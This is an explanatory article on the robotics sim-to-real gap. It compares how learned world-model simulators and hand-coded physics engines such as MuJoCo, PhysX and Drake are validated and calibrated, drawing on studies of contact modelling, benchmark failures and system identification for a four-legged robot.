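# The sim-to-real gap in robotics, and how checking a learned simulator differs from calibrating hand-coded physics

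## Simulators, robots and the gap between them

A robot simulator is a program that predicts what a robot and the things around it will do. Engineers use simulators to train and test the software that controls a robot before running it on the real machine. The predictions are never exact, so software that does well in simulation may do badly on the real robot. The older kind of simulator computes motion from physics equations that people wrote down, while a newer kind learns to predict motion from recordings. The two need different checks because an engineer can find and correct a wrong mass or friction value in a hand-coded simulator, but a learned one has no such value to correct.

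### One arm and one block

A simple example is a robot arm on a table, with a gripper at its end and a wooden block in front of it. The *state* is the full condition of this scene at one moment: the angle and speed of every joint, how far the gripper is open, where the block is and how it is moving. An *action* is a command to the robot, such as turning the third joint at a certain speed for the next twentieth of a second. The control software receives only *observations*, such as camera images and joint readings, which leave out part of the state. For example, the gripper may hide the block from the camera. A *policy* is the program that chooses actions based on the observations. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting state, action after action, until the block is in the air or the time is up. Rollouts can be real or simulated.

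*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), puts this into standard notation. The transition dynamics $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state, given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The observation model $O(z_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each observation $z_t$ in a given state. A reward function $R$ scores each step; for the block, the reward could be 1 at the step when it reaches the required height and 0 at every other step. Nobody knows the real dynamics $T_{\text{real}}$ or the real observation model $O_{\text{real}}$ exactly, and a simulator approximates them with $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{sim}}$.

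### Why engineers simulate

On a real arm, somebody has to put the block back after every attempt, the gears wear, and a bad early policy may drive the gripper into the table. A simulated arm avoids these problems, and an engineer can restart it from exactly the same state, which is impossible in a real scene. Aljalbout and colleagues note that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They credit this kind of training for four-legged robots that cross rough ground and racing drones that have beaten human champions.

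Testing is the other use, and it has become more pressing as policies have improved. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on using learned simulators as test environments, calls evaluation the main bottleneck in work on robot policies, since each real rollout occupies a robot and a person to watch it. There is no obvious way round the rollouts: according to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), the error that a policy shows during training gives little indication of how often it will succeed. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports tests of 100 tasks on each of three robot platforms, and remarks that most earlier studies of such policies compared a few methods on a few tasks. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action: a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction.)

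If two policies pick up the block in 50% and 60% of attempts, 30 rollouts of each are too few to compare them reliably. The standard error of the difference between their measured success rates is about 13 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. With 3,000 rollouts each, it falls to about 1.3 points. Few laboratories can run 6,000 real rollouts to compare two policies, but a simulator can easily run that many. However, the extra rollouts reduce only the random error in the simulated success rate, which may still be far from the real one.

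### Two kinds of simulator

A *hand-coded simulator* computes each next state from equations that people wrote. The equations contain adjustable numbers called *parameters*, such as the mass of the block or the friction between the block and the table. MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim are well-known simulators of this kind. Someone who doubts the simulated mass can weigh the real block and enter the result. Aljalbout and colleagues call such programs white-box simulators because people can inspect how they work.

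A *learned simulator* is a model that engineers train on recordings of what followed which action, and then use in place of the hand-coded program. The literature mostly calls it a world model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write the general form as

$$P\big(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+H} \;\big|\; x_t;\; a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1};\; l\big),$$

which is a probability distribution over the next $H$ states $x$, given the present one, a sequence of actions $a$ and, in some models, an instruction $l$ in words. In robotics $x$ is most often a camera image, so the prediction is a short video. A model that merely produces believable video does not qualify under their definition. The predicted future has to change with the action in the way that matters for control: if the policy steers the gripper to the left of the block, the video should show it missing. They call models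 with this property *action-conditioned* world models.

Researchers already use learned simulators in both of the ways above. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, describes the Robotic World Model, in which a policy trains on predicted rollouts before it runs on the robot. It also cites Google's Gemini Robotics team, which tested its policies inside a simulator based on the video model Veo. Learned simulators are attractive because a model trained on real recordings might match reality more closely than simplified equations do. Aljalbout and colleagues think this is possible, but they also note that errors compound over long predictions and that the models generalise poorly to new environments and need a lot of data.

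### Reality gap and performance gap

"The sim-to-real gap" can mean two things, and Aljalbout and colleagues give each its own definition. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its two main parts are a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

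$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the survey leaves the choice open. In words: take states and actions from the real environment, ask in each case how much the simulator's prediction differs from what really follows, and average. The perception gap does the same for what the sensors return. (Differences in how motors carry out commands, and in details such as communication delays, also count towards the reality gap.)

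The *performance gap* concerns one particular policy $\pi$. Its expected score in an environment $M$ is

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right],$$

where $b_t$ is what the policy can infer about the state from its observations and actions so far, $T$ is now the length of the rollout, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The performance gap is the absolute difference between two such scores:

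$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

In the block example, a successful lift earns a reward of 1, so $J$ is the success rate if we ignore the discount. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a performance gap of 0.3.

The performance gap can be small even when the gap between the simulator and reality is large. Suppose a block weighs 50 grams in simulation and 150 grams in reality. A policy that has learned to grip hard enough to hold 500 grams lifts the block in both, so its performance gap is zero. A second policy, trained with a penalty on effort, grips just hard enough to hold 80 grams. It succeeds every time in simulation and drops the real block every time, so its performance gap is 1, the largest possible. The same simulator error can therefore produce different performance gaps, depending on whether it affects something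 the policy relies on.

Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary for transfer. They cite research in which models that were accurate mainly in the regions where the robot scores well gave better control than models that spread their accuracy evenly. They also cite Guzman and colleagues, who found that choosing a simulator's physical parameters for the control performance they produced worked better than choosing the most likely values. *Contact-Anchored Policies* similarly tests a policy across many procedurally generated scenes instead of copying one real room as faithfully as possible, on the argument that a policy can hardly overfit to all of them. The paper also warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn gains in a simulated score into gains on the robot. The size of the reality gap alone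 therefore does not determine whether it is harmful.

The dynamics gap is an average over states and actions from the real environment, so it depends on what the robot was doing there. A simulator can have a small dynamics gap on recordings of careful grasps and still be badly wrong about what happens when the gripper hits the block at speed. The survey states the aim of transfer as finding the policy that makes the performance gap smallest. A policy that never moves the arm literally meets that aim, because it scores zero in both simulation and reality. But engineers want a high real score, and a small performance gap is useful to them because it lets them predict that score from the simulated one.

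### Where the idea comes from

Researchers worried about the sim-to-real gap before it had that name. Rodney Brooks discussed the difficulty of moving programs evolved in simulation onto real mobile robots in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), a paper from the first European conference on artificial life, held in Paris in December 1991. He saw "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs that worked in simulation would fail completely on real robots, because real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones.

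Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) titled their paper *Noise and the Reality Gap*, though in the text they write of the "correspondence" between simulation and reality. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, and fitted its equations to measurements of the real sensors and wheels. They then evolved small neural networks in simulation to steer the robot either around obstacles or towards a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had no random noise, as much as they had measured on the real robot, or double that. They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, then loaded the winning networks onto the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

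| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking the light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters assigned the marks by their own judgement, and single runs within one cell differ by several points, so the averages are weak evidence. The causes of the failures are more informative. Two networks had come to rely on something that was true only in the simulator. One, evolved without noise, turned by exactly ninety degrees each time in simulation and circled the arena indefinitely, with a high score. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, and because the network ignored the sensors on one side, it ran into things. Too much noise also did harm. The other network, a light-seeking one, drove forward when both of its sensor signals exceeded a threshold at the same moment, and it needed the exaggerated noise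 for that to happen. On the real robot it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

Jakobi and colleagues disagreed with Brooks and concluded that simulation could work, at least for simple cases. They added that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most robots, and that their method would quickly become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

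### Verification, validation and calibration

Engineers who simulate air flow or ice sheets had to decide when to trust a simulator long before roboticists faced the same question with video models, and they have fixed meanings for three words. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) is the current standard for this vocabulary in mechanical engineering. The definitions below paraphrase those of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, as given in the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* on a NASA website.

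*Verification* means checking whether the program correctly implements and solves the model that its developers had in mind. For example, the equations for a block falling one metre without air resistance give a landing time of 0.45 seconds, so a simulated fall can be checked against them without dropping a real block. If the program gives a different time, and the error remains as its time steps get smaller, the program has a bug.

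*Validation* asks how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. This does require a real block. It also requires a stated use, because a simulator good enough to rank two gripping policies may be useless for predicting how often either will drop something. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the common short form that verification is solving the equations correctly and validation is solving the correct equations.

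*Calibration* is the adjustment of parameters to improve agreement with measurements, for example changing the friction value until the simulated block slides as far as the real one did. Because the friction value was chosen to match that slide, the match is not evidence that the simulator is right. Jakeman and colleagues therefore require validation to come after calibration and use new data. The NPARC Alliance adds that calibration improves agreement for one class of problems but may make a program less general.

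Some of these meanings fit learned simulators better than others. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish training from calibration, although both fit numbers to data. Training sets the network's internal weights, which usually have no physical meaning, whereas calibration adjusts physical inputs to the trained model, such as the friction under a glacier. Many learned simulators of robots have no such inputs.

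Verification in the strict sense, which means checking that a model solves its equations correctly, is even harder to apply to learned simulators. Many of the models that Jakeman and colleagues discuss are trained to imitate a program that solves known equations, so their output can be compared with a right answer. Even then, they report, checking the solution currently amounts to measuring the model's error on data kept out of training. They judge this insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. A model trained on videos of a robot arm has no stated equations to check its solutions against, though an engineer can still look for bugs in the training code.

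When people speak of "verifying" a learned simulator, they mostly mean validating it, which is comparing its predictions with reality for some purpose. The NPARC Alliance notes that even technical people commonly use the two words interchangeably. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a published model of a walking robot and recommends accepting a learned simulator based on how policies trained in it later perform, which tests its fitness for a use. The audit ran its policies in a hand-coded physics simulator and never on the physical robot, so their failures could in part reflect errors in that second simulator.

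## How a hand-coded physics simulator works and where it is wrong

A hand-coded simulator moves its scene forward in small, equal *time steps*. If the policy sends the arm a new command every twentieth of a second, the simulator takes many steps between commands. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that popular robot benchmarks use steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), which replays a real robot's recorded commands in simulation, uses 1-millisecond steps.

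### One time step

A step starts from the current positions $q$ and velocities $v$. For the arm and the block, $q$ holds the arm's joint angles and the block's position and orientation. The program then finds which bodies touch, where, and how deeply they overlap. This is called *collision detection*. Comparing detailed shapes takes too long, so engines use simpler shapes such as boxes, spheres or convex pieces. They represent a thin-walled basket, for example, as a ring of small convex blocks.

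The program then computes forces and accelerations. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of that engine's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau + J(q)^{T} f.$$

This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, written for a whole mechanism at once.

- $\dot v$ is the acceleration of every joint and every free object.
- $M(q)$, the inertia matrix, takes the place of the mass. It depends on $q$ because a stretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
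- $c(q,v)$ collects gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that arise when joints turn.
- $\tau$ holds the forces from motors and from springs and damping in the joints.
- $f$ holds the contact forces, along with similar forces such as the push of a joint's end stop.
- $J(q)$, the Jacobian, converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. Its transpose $J^T$ converts forces at those points into torques at the joints.

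Once $f$ is known, the acceleration is $\dot v = M^{-1}(\tau + J^T f - c)$. For a block in free fall, $\tau$ and $f$ are zero, so the formula gives the acceleration of gravity.

*Numerical integration* turns the acceleration into motion. The standard rule in physics simulation, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,\dot v_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h},$$

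where $h$ is the length of the step. (Orientations need a slightly more involved update.) The rule is an approximation, since it treats the velocity as constant within a step. A block that falls for 0.45 seconds with $h$ at 2 milliseconds ends up about 4 millimetres too low, and halving $h$ halves that error.

Finally, the program produces the sensor readings. A renderer draws the camera image from the new positions, and the program reads the joint angles, often with random noise added. The policy receives these readings when its next command is due.

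### Why contact is the hard part

Every term in the equation of motion except $f$ follows directly from the state and the motor commands. The contact force is harder because it depends on the motion that it helps to produce. One part of it, $f_n$, acts perpendicular to the surface and keeps the bodies apart. The other part, $f_t$, acts along the surface and is friction. *Coulomb's friction law* relates the two:

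$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n \ \text{ if } v_t = 0, \qquad\quad f_t = -\mu f_n\,\frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|} \ \text{ if } v_t \neq 0.$$

Here $v_t$ is the velocity at which the surfaces slide over each other, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, and double bars mean the size of a force or velocity. A 100-gram block presses on the table with a force of about 1 newton. If $\mu$ is 0.3, friction can hold the block against a sideways push of up to 0.3 newtons. If the push is 0.2 newtons, friction is also 0.2 newtons and the block stays still. If the push is 0.4 newtons, the block slides and friction is 0.3 newtons.

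Perfectly rigid bodies also obey a condition on the gap $\phi$ between them:

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad f_n \ge 0, \qquad \phi\, f_n = 0.$$

Bodies cannot overlap, surfaces can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. This is called *complementarity*. It makes the contact force switch on abruptly. The table exerts no contact force on a block just above it, but an instant later, when the block lands, the force is large. The switch usually happens partway through a time step.

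Contact forces are much harder to compute when there are several contacts at once. Each contact point can stick, slide or separate, and the state of one affects the forces at the others. A block lying flat on four corners has $3^4 = 81$ combinations, and a robot hand with twenty contact points has about 3.5 billion. According to the MuJoCo documentation, solving the exact conditions with friction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case, though typical cases may still be manageable. The exact conditions can also have more than one solution when rigid bodies touch at several points.

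### What engines compute instead

MuJoCo drops strict complementarity and replaces it with a cost. At every step it solves a *convex* optimisation problem, a kind that has one minimum and that standard methods find quickly. The resulting contact is soft. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, summarise its behaviour as

$$a_n \approx (-k\delta - b\dot\delta)\,d(\delta) + (1 - d(\delta))\,a_0,$$

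where $\delta$ is the depth of the overlap, $\dot\delta$ its rate of change, and $a_n$ the acceleration along the normal, counted as positive towards deeper overlap. The stiffness $k$ and damping $b$ are adjustable, $a_0$ is the acceleration there would be without contact, and $d(\delta)$ is a weight close to 1. Two touching bodies therefore behave roughly as if a spring and a damper sat between them.

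As a result, simulated bodies behave in ways that rigid bodies do not. The block sinks slightly into the table. A contact can keep pushing while the bodies are separating, and a block can start to slide only if it also moves slightly perpendicular to the table. Acosta and colleagues cite earlier work in which objects glided at a small distance from each other, and in which strongly softened contacts slipped slowly, as if through a thick liquid. This slow slipping could cause a held object to slide gradually out of a gripper's fingers.

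MuJoCo's developers reply that rigid contact is an approximation too. Real materials deform, and robot fingertips are often soft by design, so some overlap may be more realistic than none. This is a fair defence as long as the simulated softness resembles the real material's, which needs testing for each material.

Other engines make different compromises. Drake, a simulator from the Toyota Research Institute, computes the normal force directly from the depth and speed of the overlap. Bullet keeps the rigid conditions, but its solver may reach its iteration limit before fully solving them. PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a speed limit the user can set.

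The choice can matter a great deal. *GS-Playground* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it violently, 90 times per engine. The arm kept hold of the object in 60 of the 90 trials in both Isaac Sim and Genesis. In MuJoCo, it never did so under two of the three settings and did so at most 4 times under the third. In the paper's own engine, run on an ordinary processor, it succeeded in all 90. That engine's developers ran the test and did not repeat it on a real arm, so the results show that the engines behave differently but not which one is right.

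### The engines in use in 2026

PhysX and Bullet began as engines for games and animation, where motion mainly has to look plausible (*ComFree-Sim*, 2026), while MuJoCo and Drake were aimed at robotics. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) says MuJoCo is still widely used for walking and for tasks with a lot of contact. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab add realistic rendering and large-scale parallel simulation, usually on top of PhysX.

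Newton is a new framework into which users can plug different solvers. Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA developed it together and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2025). Çelebi (2026) reported the release of version 1.0 in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* (2026), one of Newton's solvers is MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and Isaac Lab can run on the framework.

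Simulators with different names can therefore share a contact model, so a policy that works in "both MuJoCo and Newton" may have been tested on the same one twice. *Genie Sim Benchmark* notes that its MuJoCo and Newton runs use the same contact rules and that only PhysX differs. Among the benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa run on MuJoCo, whereas *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a large collection of robot tests, lists RoboTwin, RoboLab and RoboDojo among those that run on PhysX.

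### Four kinds of error

Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen causes of the reality gap. To repair a simulator, it helps to sort these causes by what would have to change: a parameter, an equation, the numerical method, or the model of the sensors, motors and delays.

A simulator can use the right equation with the wrong parameter values. Suppose the gripper pushes the block and releases it at half a metre per second. By Coulomb's law, the block slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed at release, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. That is 4.2 centimetres if $\mu$ is 0.3 and 6.4 if it is 0.2. If the simulator uses 0.3 but the real value is 0.2, the block stops about two centimetres past its target. Correcting $\mu$ fixes this, at least until the surface wears.

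*Wrong or missing equations.* The torque an electric motor can produce depends on the battery voltage, which drops when the motors draw a lot of current. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely model this drop. A legged robot may then jump well in simulation but fall short in reality, because its motors produce less torque than simulated when it needs torque most. Lowering the simulated torque limit would only partly help, since the voltage also depends on the battery's temperature and age.

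Even when a simulator's equations and parameters are right, the program can introduce numerical error by solving the equations inaccurately. The MuJoCo documentation includes a pendulum mechanism whose simulated motion diverges with the engine's Euler method but conserves energy well with the more accurate fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. Over a long task, small numerical errors can add up until a policy that worked in simulation drifts off course on the robot.

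Zhou and colleagues describe a RoboTwin trial in which a policy placed a can in a basket and let go, but the can shot out at 22 metres per second and the benchmark recorded a failure. They traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. In the version that RoboTwin uses, the distance computation treats triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area, and the small pieces of a thin basket wall fall under that limit. PhysX then calculates an overlap of about 21 millimetres between objects that do not touch. Removing that overlap within one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of more than 5 metres per second.

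They also put the can in the basket at 300 resting positions with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of them, while MuJoCo, which removes an overlap more gradually, did so in 5%. After they lowered the threshold to the value in a later PhysX version, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, compared with 89 before. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed. Verification can catch this error, because establishing that two separate objects do not overlap doesn't require a real can. The symptom is a policy that does better on the real robot than in simulation.

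*Sensor, actuator and delay errors.* In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly. Real motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's control software may filter the command in ways the user cannot see. If a gripper pushing the block at half a metre per second stops 50 milliseconds late, the block ends up 2.5 centimetres too far. At higher speeds, the same delay can make the arm jerk or oscillate. *Embodied First Exam* addresses part of this problem by modelling motors on manufacturers' measurements of torque, speed and friction. Many simulators also model depth camera errors as simple random noise, but real cameras lose data at the edges of objects, so a policy may misjudge where the edge of the block is.

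The same error can have different causes. If a block stops two centimetres too far, the cause could be low friction, a late motor, or both.

### Tests against measured motion

Researchers measure such errors by recording a real motion and simulating it from the same starting state. In an early example, *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) compared several simulators with motion-capture recordings of a Kinova arm reaching for and interacting with objects.

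Acosta and colleagues studied impacts using 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They simulated each toss in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet. They entered the cube's measured size and mass, then chose the friction, stiffness and damping that gave each engine the smallest error over the recordings.

| Engine | Mean position error | Mean rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
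|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

All three engines reproduced the general motion. The rotation errors varied widely from toss to toss, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, partly because a simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced and settled on another face. The cubes simulated in Drake and Bullet bounced too little. Those in MuJoCo bounced more, but their impacts were softer and longer, and no setting corrected this across all tosses.

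The researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the surface, but none of the engines did best with that value. Each engine's best-fitting value seems to compensate for its simplified contact model, so it depends partly on the engine as well as the surface.

They also simulated 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, by feeding its measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo. Both engines predicted well how quickly the landing slowed the robot's body. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, however, the simulated robot twisted more than the real one, probably because a real rubber sole touches the ground over an area, which resists twisting, while both simulators used contact points, which do not. Newton offers contact patches to address this problem. The comparison covered only 50 milliseconds around each landing, to limit the effect of other errors in the robot model,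 so it provides little evidence of how well either engine predicts a whole jump.

Robot arms that strike heavy objects are harder to compare with a simulation. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that the real arm vibrates after a hit and that contacts meant to happen together may happen at slightly different times, so the measured velocity differs from one repetition to the next. The researchers therefore judged the predicted velocity by how much the controller had to correct after the impact.

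In the broadest recent test, *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded objects with motion capture, running 20 trials per task. They rebuilt 14 of the tasks in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, using measured physical parameters and leaving the other settings at their defaults. The table gives some of their results as ratios. A ratio of 1 means the simulated motion differed from the average real motion by as much as a typical single real trial did.

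| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Falling wedges and pyramids | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Stretching cloth | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Flinging cloth | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Twisting soft foam | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |

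Two of the three engines simulated sliding well, though the real cubes on the slope varied so much between trials that a low ratio of simulation error to real variation was easier to reach. All three simulated bouncing, fast-moving cloth and soft foam badly. No engine was best at everything, and the same engine could be excellent at simulating cloth being stretched but very poor at simulating cloth being flung.

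The simulators also failed to reproduce Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which one steel ball strikes a row and the ball at the far end swings out. Isaac Sim passed on only about a fifth as much momentum as the real cradle did, the Newton engine passed on about a quarter, and Genesis produced no valid run. A plausible explanation is that the engines solve all the contacts in a time step together, whereas in the real toy the shock travels from ball to ball.

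These numbers depend on the time step and the parameters as well as the equations. Wang and colleagues simulated rigid objects in steps of 5.6 milliseconds, eight times as long as those of Acosta and colleagues, and a ball's impact may be shorter than one such step. They also used measured parameters, and the cube tosses suggest that an engine does not always predict best with measured values. Smaller steps and fitted parameters would probably reduce some of the errors but are unlikely to remove them all, since Acosta and colleagues used both and their engines still generally failed to reproduce the bounce.

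## Calibrating a hand-coded simulator against measurements

When a simulator's equations are roughly right, an engineer can often remove much of its error by choosing better parameter values. Roboticists call this calibration *system identification*. Aljalbout and colleagues report that it has repeatedly proved crucial for transferring navigation, walking and object-handling policies to real robots. Engineers now fit control rates and motor delays as well as physical quantities such as mass. The main danger is that one wrong value can hide another error and make the fit look good.

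### One slide, one parameter

Suppose an engineer wants the friction coefficient between the wooden block and the table. Calibration then takes five steps.

1. Record a real motion. The gripper pushes the block and releases it at 1 metre per second, and the block stops after 0.17 metres.
2. Replay the motion in the simulator from the same starting state. With a guessed friction coefficient of 0.40, the simulated block stops after 0.13 metres.
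3. Measure the mismatch, which is 4 centimetres.
4. Adjust the parameter and replay until the mismatch is as small as possible. At 0.30 the two distances agree.
5. Test the result on a motion that played no part in the fit.

With a single slide the engineer can skip the search, because Coulomb's law gives the stopping distance as $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$. Solving for friction gives

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{2gd} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.17} \approx 0.30.$$

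The same law predicts that a block released at 2 metres per second will slide 0.68 metres, four times as far. If the real block does so, the engineer has some evidence for both the friction value and the law.

### Fitting a whole robot

No such formula exists for a walking robot, so engineers search for the parameters numerically. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, did this for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with a 4.7-kilogram payload mounted low at the rear of its body. They fitted the mass, centre of mass and moments of inertia of the robot's body, along with constants that describe its motors. (A moment of inertia measures how strongly a body resists being turned about an axis.)

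They recorded the robot while it walked and performed hand-designed motions, and cut the recordings into short clips. Then they looked for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest loss:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{k}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| x^{\text{real}}_{t+1,k} - x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1,k}(\theta) \big\|^2_{W_x} + \big\| \theta - \theta_0 \big\|^2_{W_\theta}.$$

Each clip $k$ has $H$ time steps. The simulated robot starts in the clip's first recorded state and receives the recorded commands. The first term adds up how far its state is from the real robot's at each step. The state $x$ includes the position, orientation and speed of the body and the angle and speed of every joint. Because these have different units, the weights $W_x$ set how much each kind of error counts. The second term penalises values far from the starting guess $\theta_0$, which comes from the manufacturer's description of the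 robot.

The researchers got better results from clips of random length, between 0.05 and 2 seconds, than from any fixed length they tried. In very short clips, a wrong mass has too little time to noticeably affect the robot's motion. In long ones, replaying fixed commands becomes unstable because nothing corrects a simulated robot that has begun to tip over.

To minimise the loss, they used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The algorithm starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over parameter values, centred on the current guess. It draws a batch of candidates from this distribution and simulates all the clips with each one to compute its loss. It then moves the centre towards the candidates with the lowest loss, reshapes the distribution to favour the directions in which they lie, and draws the next batch. The search stops when the distribution settles.

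CMA-ES needs only the value of the loss, not its slope. This suits Isaac Gym, the simulator in the study, which does not compute slopes but can run many candidates in parallel. Not every set of numbers describes a possible object. For example, no moment of inertia can exceed the sum of the other two. The researchers therefore searched over transformed variables that always correspond to a physically possible body.

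### Choosing informative motions

Some motions reveal a parameter much better than others. If the engineer can measure the block's stopping distance to within 5 millimetres, a slide at 1 metre per second determines the friction coefficient to within about 0.009. A slide at 2 metres per second determines it to within about 0.002, because the same change in friction moves the stopping point four times as far. A block at rest gives no information about sliding friction.

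*Fisher information* expresses this idea for many parameters at once. If the motion has random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the information in a recording is approximately

$$F \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\right)^{T},$$

where $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The derivatives measure how much the prediction changes when a parameter changes. By a theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound, the inverse of $F$ sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so a recording with more information allows a more precise fit.

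Sobanbabu and colleagues used this in the second stage of their method, SPI-Active. Using the parameters from the first stage, they simulated many sequences of commands and picked the one with the smallest total of these variance limits. The commands set the speed, gait and body tilt of an existing walking policy, because optimising the joint movements directly could have made the robot behave erratically. The chosen sequences were faster than ordinary walking and included more pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together. The researchers recorded the real robot performing them and fitted the parameters again.

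For the held-out test, a person drove the robot by remote control for 60 seconds. With the uncalibrated model's error set to 1, the error in the predicted body position was 0.87 after the first stage and 0.67 after the second. The error in the joint angles fell similarly, to 0.72, but the error in the body's velocity fell only to 0.91.

The researchers then trained policies with each set of parameters and ran them on the robot. The table gives their errors relative to those of a policy trained on the uncalibrated model.

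| Simulator used for training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a velocity | Following a body tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uncalibrated, parameters varied more widely | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Calibrated, first stage | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated, both stages | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 42 to 63%, which matches the first three tasks. On the fourth task, tracking a body tilt, the improvement was 27%. The first stage had barely helped on that task, probably because the early motions involved too little tilting to reveal the parameters that govern it.

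Part of the gain may come from a better equation. Instead of ideal motors that deliver any commanded torque up to a limit, the calibrated models used

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = \kappa \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{command}}}{\kappa}\right),$$

which leaves small commands almost unchanged and weakens large ones. With $\kappa$ at 25 newton-metres, roughly the fitted value, a command for 25 newton-metres produces about 19.

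A separate comparison on the two jumps shows how much the form of this equation matters. With a separate $\kappa$ for each type of joint, the error was 45% lower than with ideal motors on the forward jump and 24% lower on the turning jump. A simpler correction, which multiplied every command by one constant, raised the errors by 30% and 54%. A constant low enough for large torques is too low for small ones, so no single value fits both.

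### Errors that cancel

The Go2 carried a 4.7-kilogram payload, but the fitted mass of its body rose by only 2.4 kilograms. The fitted moment of inertia about one horizontal axis grew about sixteenfold, which the researchers considered too much for the payload's shape and position. They suspected overfitting, or that errors in some parameters had offset errors in others because the robot had not pitched and rolled enough. Even so, the fitted values gave better predictions and better policies than the uncalibrated model, which also included the payload.

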